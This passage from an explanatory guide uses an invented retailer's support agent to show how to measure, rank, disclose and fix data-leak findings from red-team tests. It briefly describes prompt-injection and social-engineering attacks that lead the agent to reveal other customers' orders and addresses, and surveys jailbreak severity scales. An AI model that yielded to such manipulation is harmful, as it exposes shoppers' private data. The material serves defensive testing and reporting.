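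A customer can also test the agent herself in a trial shop. The Alliance's guidelines for customers warn against relying only on the provider's audits, and a trial doesn't expose anyone's transcripts. But if 0.5% of attempts like hers cause a leak, as in EV-151, 20 attempts give her only about a 10% chance of seeing one. A trial is better for checking a particular fix. For example, she can ask the agent for an order that another test shopper placed.

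### The EU Code as a model for answering

Two measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI could help Pellwick write its own disclosure policy, although neither binds it.

Under Measure 1.2 of the European Union's transparency chapter, signatories publish a contact address and give companies that build on their models the documentation intended for them. They also provide further information on request, normally within 14 days, if those companies need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties. Signatories may protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

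Pellwick could promise its customers the same: an address for security questions, a standard set of documents, and a 14-day deadline for anything else. The measure's weak point is the word "necessary", because the supplier is the first to judge what a customer needs and has an interest in judging narrowly. Pellwick could reduce this problem by listing in the contract what it will always provide, including the latest leak test and all open findings.

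Under Measure 10.2 of the safety and security chapter, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the measure doesn't list embarrassment as a reason. Pellwick could apply the same test to its own summary, add personal data as a reason for removal, and mark each place where it removed something. A note such as "exact wording of two attacks removed until the fix ships" would show readers what is missing so they can ask about it.

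### A weak answer and a strong one

The shop's questionnaire includes this question: "Do you test for data leakage, and what did you find?" Here is a weak answer, with invented details:

> Yes, we regularly run adversarial tests. In our latest major evaluation, the agent resisted 97% of attacks, and we addressed the issues we found.

The 97% is real, but it belongs to release 4.2, which no customer ever used. The reviewer can't tell how many attacks there were, whether 97% is good, or which issues Pellwick addressed. "Addressed" could mean that somebody fixed them or that somebody discussed them in a meeting. The answer also hides the open finding. A stronger answer, also invented, would be:

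> Before each release, we make 400 attempts to get another customer's data out of the agent, and we block any release with more than 4 leaks. On October 13, 2026, release 4.2 leaked data in 12 of the 400 attempts, and we blocked it. Nine of those leaks happened because our order-lookup tool did not check who had placed the order, so we added that check. On November 16, we repeated the 400 attempts on release 4.3, the version you would get, and 2 leaked data. We also made 60 new attempts to get around the check, and none worked. One problem is still open: the agent can give a gift recipient the buyer's home address. We plan to fix this in release 4.4 by January 29, 2027. Until then, you can switch off gift tracking. We tested only in English, in chats of up to 20 messages, with our supplier's model version of August 20, 2026. You can read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.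 H. Brandt, head of security, December 7, 2026.

The reviewer can check nearly every sentence against a record, and she has a decision to make about gift tracking. She should still treat the numbers with some caution. With 2 leaks in 400 attempts, the 95% interval for the leak rate is about 0.1% to 1.8%. Even if 60 new attempts produced no leaks, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. For F-31, the check is better evidence, because the tool no longer returns the order, whatever the shopper has persuaded the agent to request. A reviewer who understands software should ask to see that check.

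A customer might then ask whether release 4.1, which shops were using in October, had the same flaw. Pellwick can't answer that from EV-142, which covers only release 4.2. Pellwick should have run the twelve successful attacks on release 4.1 as soon as it found them.

Pellwick's sales staff may object that the strong answer admits to 14 leaks while a competitor admits to none. They have a point, because a hurried reviewer may prefer the supplier with the smaller number. But a competitor that has never tested for leaks can truthfully write that it has found none. The reviewer can guard against this by asking every supplier how many times it tried to cause a leak and what it fixed afterwards.

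### Hard cases

Suppose Pellwick's model supplier withdraws the August version and Pellwick switches to a new one on January 11, 2027. Its December 7 answer still describes the process correctly, but the result of 2 leaks in 400 attempts is for a model it no longer uses. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, an auditor asks how the customer keeps its assurance current when a provider updates a model, so Pellwick needs an answer too. It should run the 400 attempts on the new version before switching and send the result to every customer who received the old figures, so it needs a list of who received which answer. It could also put an expiry date on each answer, but a date alone wouldn't help here because the model changed only five weeks later.

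Pellwick should include the open finding, F-32, in the answer itself, though suppliers can be tempted to delay answering until the fix is ready, or to write "yes" and hope for no follow-up. The Cloud Security Alliance explained at the launch that its Level 2 rules allow a "yes" in AI-CAIQ for a control with minor gaps if the company documents the gaps, a plan and a target date. A customer who reads only the "yes" answers would miss those gaps. Pellwick should also tell the shops already using release 4.3 no later than the same day. Otherwise a prospective buyer would know to switch off gift tracking while paying customers continued to expose their shoppers' addresses.

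The third difficulty arises when Pellwick relies on its supplier's tests. Suppose the shop asks whether the agent can be made to write abusive messages, and Pellwick has only the model developer's report. Pellwick should name the report, its date and the model version, and state that it did not repeat the test. It can also ask the developer what changed since the previous version and whether the developer tested again with simulated attacks after fixing problems. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors look for both at model providers.

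The developer's result on abusive language may apply reasonably well to Pellwick's agent, but a result on data leaks would not, because the developer never tested the order-lookup tool. Pellwick should run its own test wherever its tools or instructions could affect the result.

The developer's report may also be confidential, in which case Pellwick can't forward it without permission. Under Measure 1.2, companies that build on the model have the right to request information, but a shop that only uses Pellwick's agent probably doesn't. Pellwick therefore has to make the request, ask for permission to share the reply, and possibly wait 14 days. It should do this whenever it adopts a new model version, because if it waits for the shop's questionnaire, it may miss the shop's deadline.

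## Counting failures by severity and spotting recurring classes

A shop's reviewer asks about the release her shop would get. Pellwick's directors also want to know whether the agent is getting safer with each release and whether old mistakes keep coming back. Pellwick can answer them only if it counts failures and findings the same way every time.

### Turning failures into findings

Someone first has to confirm that each failure is real. M. Sorley did this in October and overturned one of the scorer's 13 flags. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on two Anthropic models, and the testers counted an apparent success only after a second, independent judgement. The reviewer also needs a written definition of a failure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model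 for Cyber Misuse*, recommend agreeing on one before testing starts. Pellwick had already settled whether a street name without a house number is a leak, so M. Sorley didn't have to decide with the score in front of her.

She then merges duplicates. Two failures belong to the same finding if one change to the system would stop both. Nine of October's twelve leaks belong together under F-31 because a check in the order-lookup tool stops them all. The other three come from a problem in instructions that the tools team doesn't write, so filing them under F-31 would have made that team responsible for a problem outside its work.

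The last step is to name the cause, using a name that describes what somebody has to change. Suppose several of the nine leaks began with a tester posing as a courier. If M. Sorley had called the finding "agent believes couriers", an engineer might have told the agent to distrust couriers and left the tool open to anyone with a different story.

Pellwick needs both counts. The number of findings shows the directors how much there is to fix, and the number of failures gives a rough idea of how easily each problem occurs.

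### Ranking findings by severity

*Severity* is a rank of how much harm a finding could do, and people assign it using a written rule. In an invented example, Pellwick's rule scores each finding from 1 to 3 on harm, ease of triggering and reach.

| Score | Harm | Ease of triggering | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annoyance | Inside knowledge or dozens of tries | A few unusual orders |
| 2 | Lost money, or private data that puts nobody in danger | Some skill and several tries | One group of shoppers |
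| 3 | Danger to a person, such as a stranger learning a home address | An ordinary question or a simple trick | Any shopper in any shop |

A total of 3 or 4 is Low, 5 or 6 is Medium, 7 or 8 is High, and 9 is Critical. F-31 gets 9, because order numbers run in sequence and anyone can guess one. F-32 gets 8. An honest question from a gift recipient can trigger it, but it exposes only people who send gifts. Harm here means the worst plausible result. Most recipients already know where the buyer lives, but one may be a former partner the buyer has moved away from.

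Adding the scores can give a finding the wrong rank. If the agent told every shopper in every shop a bad joke, the total would be 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, or High. Pellwick therefore caps findings with a harm score of 1 at Medium and ranks those with a harm score of 3 as at least High. The rank also affects who may decide to leave a finding unfixed.

Published severity scales weigh these factors differently. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an early one. In the resulting table, a prompt-injection flaw is Critical if an attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence what the AI writes, Microsoft assesses the problem separately as a content issue. The prompt-injection entries don't distinguish a flaw that exposes one user from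 one that exposes all users.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a flaw's score on CVSS, the usual scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws, and raises it according to what the agent can do. The assessor gives ten traits, such as acting without human approval or remembering earlier sessions, a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The formula is:

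AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

Here *B* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten traits. *T* ranges from 0.5 to 1 depending on whether a working attack exists, and *M* ranges from 0.67 to 1 depending on the protective measures. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. With *B* = 8.7, *F* = 8, *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1, the score is 9.7, which raises the flaw from High to Critical.

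An assessor who believes her company's measures are "strong" can use *M* to lower any Critical finding to Medium, because the part in brackets can't exceed 10 and the final score then can't exceed 6.7. OWASP tells assessors to use *M* = 1 unless they can demonstrate effective, validated measures, so Pellwick's auditor should ask for that evidence.

AI developers have proposed scales for rating the severity of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 with five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The scale adds up scores for how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. People may raise the resulting level but never lower it.

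In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped found, released version 1.0 of a similar framework with four scores from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

| Scale | Harm | Ease of triggering | Reach |
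|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, prompt injection | Whose data or powers the attacker gets | Whether the victim must act; ease of exploitation | No separate score |
| OWASP, AIVSS | CVSS impact, raised for agent traits | CVSS, and whether a working attack exists | Effects on connected systems |
| Anthropic, draft | Gain over existing hacking tools | Effort to use; effort to find | Number of targets and tasks |
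| Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | Gain over existing hacking tools | Effort to use; effort to find | Range of attack types |

The two jailbreak scales suit companies that train powerful models. F-31 gives nobody a new hacking ability, so on Anthropic's scale it would score zero for capability gain and be rated "Informational", although it can reveal to a stalker where someone lives. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also suits Pellwick poorly, because 40% of its score depends on how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects. A company like Pellwick is better off with its own short rule and a note of how its ranks compare with Microsoft's or OWASP's.

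None of the severity scales supports averaging scores. OWASP warns against it because the steps between scores don't represent equal amounts of harm. If Pellwick had one Critical finding scored 9 and nine Low findings scored 3 each, the average would be 3.6, and a director who saw only that figure would think nothing was seriously wrong.

### Whether two people would give the same rank

A written rule is of limited use if two people use it to rank the same finding and get different results. CERT/CC, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a pilot study of how well analysts agreed when sorting ordinary software flaws by urgency. While preparing the study, the team assessed one flaw twice because their understanding of the categories had changed materially after the first three flaws. Pellwick should likewise rank its first few findings again once people are used to the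 rule.

Experts can disagree about whether something is a failure. In June 2026, the White House had a report of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but complied when someone asked it to fix the code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

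Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity. Pellwick's tools team would have a similar interest in ranking F-31 low, so somebody else should rank it.

Pellwick can measure agreement itself by having two people separately rank the same old findings. Suppose they rank 40 findings and give the same rank to 30, or 75%. Some of those matches are luck, which a standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for. If they would agree on 35% by chance, given how often each person uses each rank, kappa is (0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.62. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Reading the ten disagreements one by one shows which words in the rule are unclear.

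### Counts, rates and chance

In the invented run EV-178, in April 2027, Pellwick tests release 4.5 with 900 attempts, and 18 of them leak data. October's run had 12 leaks in 400 attempts. A chart of raw counts would show a 50% increase, but the failure rate fell from 3.0% to 2.0%.

Failure counts often rise because people look harder for failures. According to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. The jump followed Anthropic's announcement that the model could find such flaws by itself. Many of the disclosed flaws had probably been in the software for years.

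The fall from 3.0% to 2.0% could be chance. October's result is compatible with a range of true failure rates, and Wilson's method finds that range. It keeps every true rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* is no more than *z* standard errors away:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

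[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 in 400, the interval is 1.7% to 5.2%, and for 18 in 900 it is 1.3% to 3.1%. A true rate of 2.5%, for example, would fit both results, so Pellwick hasn't established an improvement. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), doesn't work when there are no failures. For 0 leaks in 400 it gives 0% to 0%, whereas Wilson's method gives 0% to about 1%.

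Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the releases is fairly clear, so it is better to compare the releases directly. If both releases had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one percentage point about 27% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 3% to 2%, Pellwick would need about 3,800 attempts on each release.

Rates can also cover different numbers of attempts. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports some results as the chance of a break within one attempt. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates "within 15 attacks", and the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, has 2.3%. If attacks succeed independently, that is only about 0.16% per attack, while Pellwick's 2.0% per attempt would become 26% within 15.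 The tests differ in other ways too, so the two figures don't belong on one chart.

Severity adds something that the overall rate leaves out.

| Severity | October: findings (failures) | April: findings (failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 (9) | 1 (4) |
| High | 1 (3) | 1 (5) |
| Medium | 0 | 1 (9) |
| Total | 2 (12 in 400) | 3 (18 in 900) |

Half of April's failures come from a Medium finding, but Pellwick again has a Critical one.

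### When the tests change

The October and April results are hard to compare, both because of chance and because the runs used different tests. April's run repeated the old 400 attempts and added 500 new ones, most of them aimed at features introduced in January with release 4.4. Some use long, code-like passages, which models can mistake for genuine instructions, as Gray Swan's chief scientist Zico Kolter warned in iAfrica's report.

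To find out what changed, Pellwick splits April's result and also runs the 500 new attempts on release 4.4.

| Release | Tested | Leaks in the old 400 | Leaks in the new 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | October 2026 | 12 | Not run |
| 4.3 | November 2026 | 2 | Not run |
| 4.4 | January 2027 | 0 | 12 (run in April) |
| 4.5 | April 2027 | 5 | 13 |

On the same 900 attempts, release 4.4 leaked 12 times and release 4.5 leaked 18 times. The agent has, if anything, become worse since January, though a chart showing only October and April would suggest it had improved. The 12 leaks on release 4.4 are also bad news, because shops have been using it for months. January's clean result was reassuring only because none of the 400 old attempts touched the new features.

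On a chart, Pellwick should end the old line in April, mark the change of test set, and start a new line for the 900 attempts. It can also continue the old 400 attempts as a separate line. When the scorer changes, Pellwick can run the new scorer on stored transcripts, as it would for release 4.2.

A change in the attackers' skill is harder to see because no version number records it. A tester who has attacked the same agent for a year will probably find more leaks per hour even if nobody has changed the agent. Pellwick should record who attacked and for how long, and keep a fixed set of attempts alongside the free-form attacks.

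If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, Pellwick can't run new tests on it. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, handles a similar problem by grading systems against a reference system, as in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. For its reference, Pellwick could use a model it can download and keep. If a new test set makes that model fail twice as often as the old set did, the new tests are probably harder.

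Even a perfect series compares Pellwick's agent only with its own past. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point about AI developers, who usually compare a model with its predecessor. Its testers instead ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four models, and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest.

A finding's severity rank can also change when the finding itself has not. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Pellwick should keep a finding's original rank in its trend figures and record any later rank next to it. Otherwise, lowering old ranks would make past results look better than they did at the time.

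### What counts as a recurrence

A *recurring class* is a kind of finding that appears again after Pellwick closed an earlier one of the same kind. How many recurrences there are depends on what "the same kind" means. April's 18 failures come from three findings:

- F-46 (5 failures, High): the agent again gives gift recipients the buyer's address. Pellwick had closed F-32 in January after changing the instructions. It opened a new finding so that the January closure stays visible.
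- F-47 (9 failures, Medium): the agent can search a library of old support chats, and somebody had left customers' phone numbers in them.
- F-48 (4 failures, Critical): a new invoice tool returns any invoice without checking who placed the order.

| Finding | Has the same test failed before? | Does a closed finding have the same cause? | Is there a closed finding in the same category, "customer data disclosed"? |
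|---|---|---|---|
| F-46 | Yes, three of the five | Yes, F-32 | Yes |
| F-47 | No | No | Yes |
| F-48 | No | Yes, F-31 | Yes |

Pellwick therefore has one, two or three recurrences in April, depending on how it counts them. Counting by test misses F-48, in which a Pellwick engineer repeated October's mistake in a new tool, while counting by category includes F-47, which shares only its result with the earlier findings.

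Cause is the most useful basis for grouping findings, because the directors can act on it. After F-48, for example, Pellwick could build one access check that every tool has to use. Pellwick could count a finding as recurring if it has the same cause code as an earlier finding that was closed before the new finding's first failure.

Whether a failure counts as a recurrence can depend on how its code is worded. F-48 is new under the code "order lookup doesn't check who placed the order", but a recurrence under "tool returns records without checking whose they are". A code should describe a mistake that could happen again elsewhere, with the tool's name in a separate field.

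Having too few codes also makes unrelated findings look like repeats. Suppose Pellwick has 30 unrelated findings and each falls at random under one of ten equally common codes. On average, about 20 would share a code with an earlier finding. With 200 codes, only about 2 would. OWASP's list has ten categories of risk for agents, and F-31 could plausibly go under either "Agentic AI Tool Misuse" or "Agent Access Control Violation". A list like this is useful for checking that the tests cover every kind of problem, but it is too coarse for counting recurrences.

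The list of codes will have to change as new attacks appear. MLCommons (2026) plans to revise its taxonomy of jailbreaks periodically while keeping it stable. Pellwick will need to add the new codes to old findings and keep the old codes in the record, which might take an afternoon for a few dozen findings.

A company can also lower its number of recurrences by never closing findings. If F-31 had still been open in April, Pellwick might have added the four invoice leaks to it and reported no recurrence. Closing findings too early raises the number. The directors should therefore see the number of open findings next to the number of recurrences. If there are only two or three recurrences a year, the directors will learn more from a list with one line on each than from a percentage.

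### Regression tests

A *regression test* checks whether a previously fixed problem has returned, and the company repeats it on every later version. Pellwick's set starts with the twelve attacks that worked in October.

The two October fixes need different amounts of retesting. The fix for F-31 is program code that stops the tool from returning the order, whatever the model requests. A new model can't undo it, though an engineer who rewrites the tool can. The fix for F-32 was a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it not to give the buyer's details to other people. That sentence was still there in April but no longer worked, because release 4.5 uses a newer version of the rented model that seems to treat a gift recipient as part of the order. Any fix that relies on how a model interprets its instructions needs a new test with every model version, even if Pellwick has changed nothing.

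One try per test may not be enough, because the agent's replies vary. If the gift problem leaks an address in 20% of tries, a single try will miss it 80% of the time. Ten tries would have about an 89% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and fourteen would have about a 96% chance. The same variation makes it hard to confirm that a fix worked.

Engineers may also block only the exact wording of a saved attack instead of fixing its cause, so Pellwick should add a few new variants of each attack for every release. It should also test for refusals of legitimate requests, since Oathout and colleagues count these as failures too. After the January fix, the agent might have stopped telling gift recipients when their parcels would arrive, and leak tests would not have detected this.

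Regression tests should have their own line in the results, because including attacks Pellwick has already fixed would lower the overall failure rate. A single regression failure is enough reason to investigate, because Pellwick had already recorded that problem as fixed.

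## Measuring time to remediate

Once Pellwick has ranked its findings, its directors will want to know how quickly the company fixes them. *Time to remediate* is the time from confirming a finding to a retest that shows it fixed. Companies can also start or end the measurement at other points, and that choice can change the figure more than a year of faster fixes would.

### When the clock starts and stops

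Suppose Pellwick tries October's nine order-lookup attacks on a stored copy of release 4.1, and they work there too. That would mean shops had been running an agent with this flaw, F-31, since that release went live on July 6. The dates below are invented.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Release 4.1 goes live with the flaw | −100 |
| October 13 | Nine attacks succeed in run EV-142 | −1 |
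| October 14 | M. Sorley confirms the finding | 0 |
| October 28 | An engineer adds the missing check | 14 |
| November 16 | The attacks fail on release 4.3, in a copy of a shop | 33 |
| November 23 | Release 4.3 goes live | 40 |
| November 25 | The attacks fail on the live service | 42 |

When shops already have a flaw, Pellwick should count the days until a retest on the live service shows that the fix works. For F-31, that took 42 days. The engineer made her change in 14 days, but it protected nobody until day 40. If the flaw had existed only in release 4.2, which no shop ever used, Pellwick could have stopped counting at the retest on day 33.

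The start date matters just as much. In a test run, the scorer flags a failure within minutes, but on the live service a failure can go undiscovered for weeks. Suppose the agent leaks an address on March 1, the shop complains on March 20, and M. Sorley confirms the cause on March 26. If a fix passes its retest on April 2, remediation took 32 days counting from the leak, 13 from the complaint, or 7 from the confirmation.

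Starting the clock at confirmation is fairest to the engineers and keeps false alarms out of the figure, but a team can then look faster by confirming late. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, guards against this. Under its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), providers should evaluate a flaw within 2 to 14 days of detecting it, depending on their class of certification. They must report both when they detected the flaw and when they finished evaluating it. Pellwick should record both dates too. Its rule that a named person reads every failed transcript within five working days limits the delay.

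A target for the first step, acknowledging an alert, can also backfire. Rootly, which sells incident-response software, warns that staff will acknowledge alerts quickly without necessarily dealing with them.

### Time to detect

The 42 days leave out the 99 days from July 6 to October 13, when shops had the flaw and nobody at Pellwick knew. This is the *time to detect*, and it needs its own figure because different work shortens it. If the engineers had worked twice as fast, shops would have had the flaw for about three weeks less. If the testers had made the same attempts before release 4.1 shipped, no shop would have had it. Similarly, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the intrusions, but that was at least 84 days after they happened.

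Average time to detect can rise even as the company improves, for example when better tests uncover a flaw that has been live for two years. If nobody can tell when a flaw began, perhaps because a supplier changed a rented model without notice, Pellwick should enter the earliest and latest possible start dates. Leaving such findings out would remove some of those that took longest to detect.

### What "fixed" means when a system fails only sometimes

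Because the agent's replies vary, one clean retest of F-32, the gift problem, is weak evidence of a fix. Pellwick has to decide what failure rate it can tolerate and then retest enough times to show that the true rate is lower.

Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts leak. If the true rate were exactly 1%, each attempt would have a 99% chance of passing, and *n* independent attempts would all pass with probability 0.99ⁿ. Pellwick needs an *n* that makes this probability 5% or less:

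0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The retest therefore needs 299 clean attempts. If the true failure rate were above 1%, a clean retest of that size would be even less likely than at exactly 1%. The same calculation works for other limits.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same numbers, which is a quick way to check a supplier's claim.

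A good fix can still fail this retest. If the agent's true leak rate were 0.1%, a tenth of Pellwick's limit, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one leak in 299 attempts. The team may then want to add attempts until the total looks acceptable. One leak in 473 attempts would also support the 1% limit, but only if Pellwick had chosen 473 beforehand. If it plans 299 attempts and continues to 473 only when exactly one leaks, an agent with a true rate of 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Pellwick should write down the number of attempts before the retest starts.

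The testers also have to vary the attempts, because sending one question 299 times tests only that question. For F-32, they need to ask about a gift in many of the ways a recipient might. Even 299 clean attempts in January would not have ruled out April's leaks, because release 4.5 used a newer model.

### Four kinds of fix

Pellwick could respond to a leak with a filter, new instructions, a restricted tool or retraining. The times in this table are invented, but the last column follows from how each fix works.

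| Fix | Time to put in place | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks replies containing an address | 1 day | A description the filter doesn't recognise, such as "the house by the harbour" |
| New sentence in the agent's instructions | 3 days | A new model version, a very long chat or a clever request |
| Tool that returns less data | 2 weeks | An engineer who rewrites the tool, or builds another one without the check |
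| Retraining the model | Several months | A later model version, or requests unlike those in the training |

Because Pellwick rents its model, it may have to leave retraining to the supplier. Other companies seem to have the same difficulty. In an April 2026 press release on Business Wire, Cobalt, which sells security tests, attributed the low rate at which companies fix AI findings largely to "issues within LLM models themselves". But Pellwick controls its own tools, so it can prevent the model from leaking an address by having the tools withhold it.

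The quick fixes are still useful as a first step. Pellwick could have put a filter on release 4.1 on October 15 and then spent the following weeks on the missing check. In FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), *mitigation* reduces the risk from a flaw and *remediation* eliminates the flaw, so a fully mitigated flaw still exists. Pellwick should likewise record time to mitigate separately, which would be one day here, and keep F-31 open until day 42. If it closed F-31 once the filter was in place, it would report a one-day fix while the tool still returned any order the model requested.

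A filter can also give a company more time to fix the underlying flaw. Under FedRAMP's rules, a flaw no longer counts as reachable from the internet once something stops the harmful input on its way in. A Class B provider then has 32 days instead of 8 to deal with a flaw that has the second-highest impact rating and that attackers are likely to exploit. The extra time makes sense if harmful input has a recognisable form, as some database commands do. Attackers can phrase a prompt injection in countless ways, so Pellwick should be reluctant to give itself more time because of a filter.

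### Findings that are still open

In this invented example, Pellwick has ten confirmed findings. It closed five of them after 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 days, and the other five have been open for 15, 40, 60, 90 and 120 days. The mean for the closed findings is 15 days, but every open finding is already at least that old. If Pellwick closed the open findings today, the mean for all ten would be 40 days. Even that is too low, because the open findings will get older before they are closed.

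The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* handles this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of findings still open after *t* days, by multiplying one factor for each day on which a finding closed:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), over all closing days up to *t*

Here *dᵢ* is the number of findings that closed at that age, and *nᵢ* is the number still open just before that age, counting only findings that Pellwick had observed for at least that long.

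| Age in days | What happens | Findings in the count just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One closes | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 8 | One closes | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 12 | One closes | 8 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 15 | One leaves the count, still open | 7 | 70% |
| 20 | One closes | 6 | 70% × 5/6 = 58.3% |
| 30 | One closes | 5 | 58.3% × 4/5 = 46.7% |
| 40, 60, 90, 120 | One leaves the count each time, still open | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 46.7% |

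Pellwick's youngest open finding has been open for 15 days, and what happens after that is unknown. The calculation therefore includes it on days 5, 8 and 12, then drops it without lowering the estimated share of findings still open. The median time to remediate is the first age at which that share is 50% or less. Here it is 30 days, twice the mean for the closed findings.

The estimate is rough because it uses only ten findings. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for its error, gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 79% for the share still open after 30 days. The method also assumes that findings that leave the count would have closed at about the same pace as those that remain. This is reasonable if they leave only because the reporting date has arrived, but not if Pellwick removes the hardest ones. Findings it has formally accepted should therefore stay in the calculation as open.

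The mean of closed findings also makes a team look worse when it clears old problems. If Pellwick closed the 120-day finding today, that mean would rise from 15 to 32.5 days, while the Kaplan–Meier median would stay at 30.

### How long real findings stay open

The same gap appears in data from penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, which draws on the company's 2025 report, gives 67 days as the usual time to resolve a finding. That figure leaves out the 52% of findings that customers never resolved. With those included, the half-life (the time until half of the findings are closed) was 3.2 years. For serious findings, the usual time was 50 days and the half-life was 104 days. The data come from Cobalt, which sells the tests, so the numbers describe its customers and may not apply elsewhere.

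The post compares these results with half-lives from other vendors' data. The half-life was 252 days for flaws in application code in Veracode's data, and 361 days for flaws in internet-facing systems in SecurityScorecard's. The testers looked for different flaws in different ways, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what is normal.

Serious findings in AI products are less likely to be fixed than those in other products. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), based on more than 16,500 Cobalt tests, found that customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings in AI and language-model applications, the lowest rate of any type of test. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings overall. Testers also rated 32% of AI findings as high risk, compared with 12% of all findings.

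A year earlier, Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) put the AI resolution rate at 21%. The increase is encouraging, but a resolution rate depends on how old the findings are. Tests of language-model applications are fairly new, so customers have probably had less time to fix the findings, and part of the increase may reflect another year of work on old ones. A half-life for AI findings alone would be more informative.

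Larger organisations also take longer to resolve serious findings. In the 2025 edition, the median was 61 days for those with more than 5,000 employees and 27 days for those with 100 or fewer. A small company like Pellwick would therefore look better than it should if it compared itself with the overall figure.

Anthropic has reported an average patch time for Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in open-source software. In the project's May 2026 update, as quoted by skybrian on a blog, the company wrote that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported (14%). Security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches "weird" and criticised the company for withholding details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

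The two numbers can both be correct if the two weeks cover only patched flaws. Two weeks might be a fair estimate for all of them if Anthropic had reported most of the other 455 within the previous few days, but it would be far too low if most had been waiting for a month. An outsider would need the date of each report to tell, so Schneier's complaint about missing details is justified. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, which suggests that a backlog was growing.

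Data on ordinary software flaws show that the trend can depend on how remediation time is measured. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of the cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Yet the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Abbasi writes for Qualys, which supplied the data and promotes automated remediation. He attributes the increase in open cases to volume. The total number of cases grew by 78% to 527 million, although companies closed more of them than ever.

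According to CyberScoop, the Verizon report gives a third figure, a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. The gap between 9 and 43 days probably arises because Abbasi counts each affected machine as a case, while an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has dealt with the last machine. Measuring from CISA's listing would also give negative times for the 12% of cases that companies fixed before the listing.

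### Mean times and small numbers

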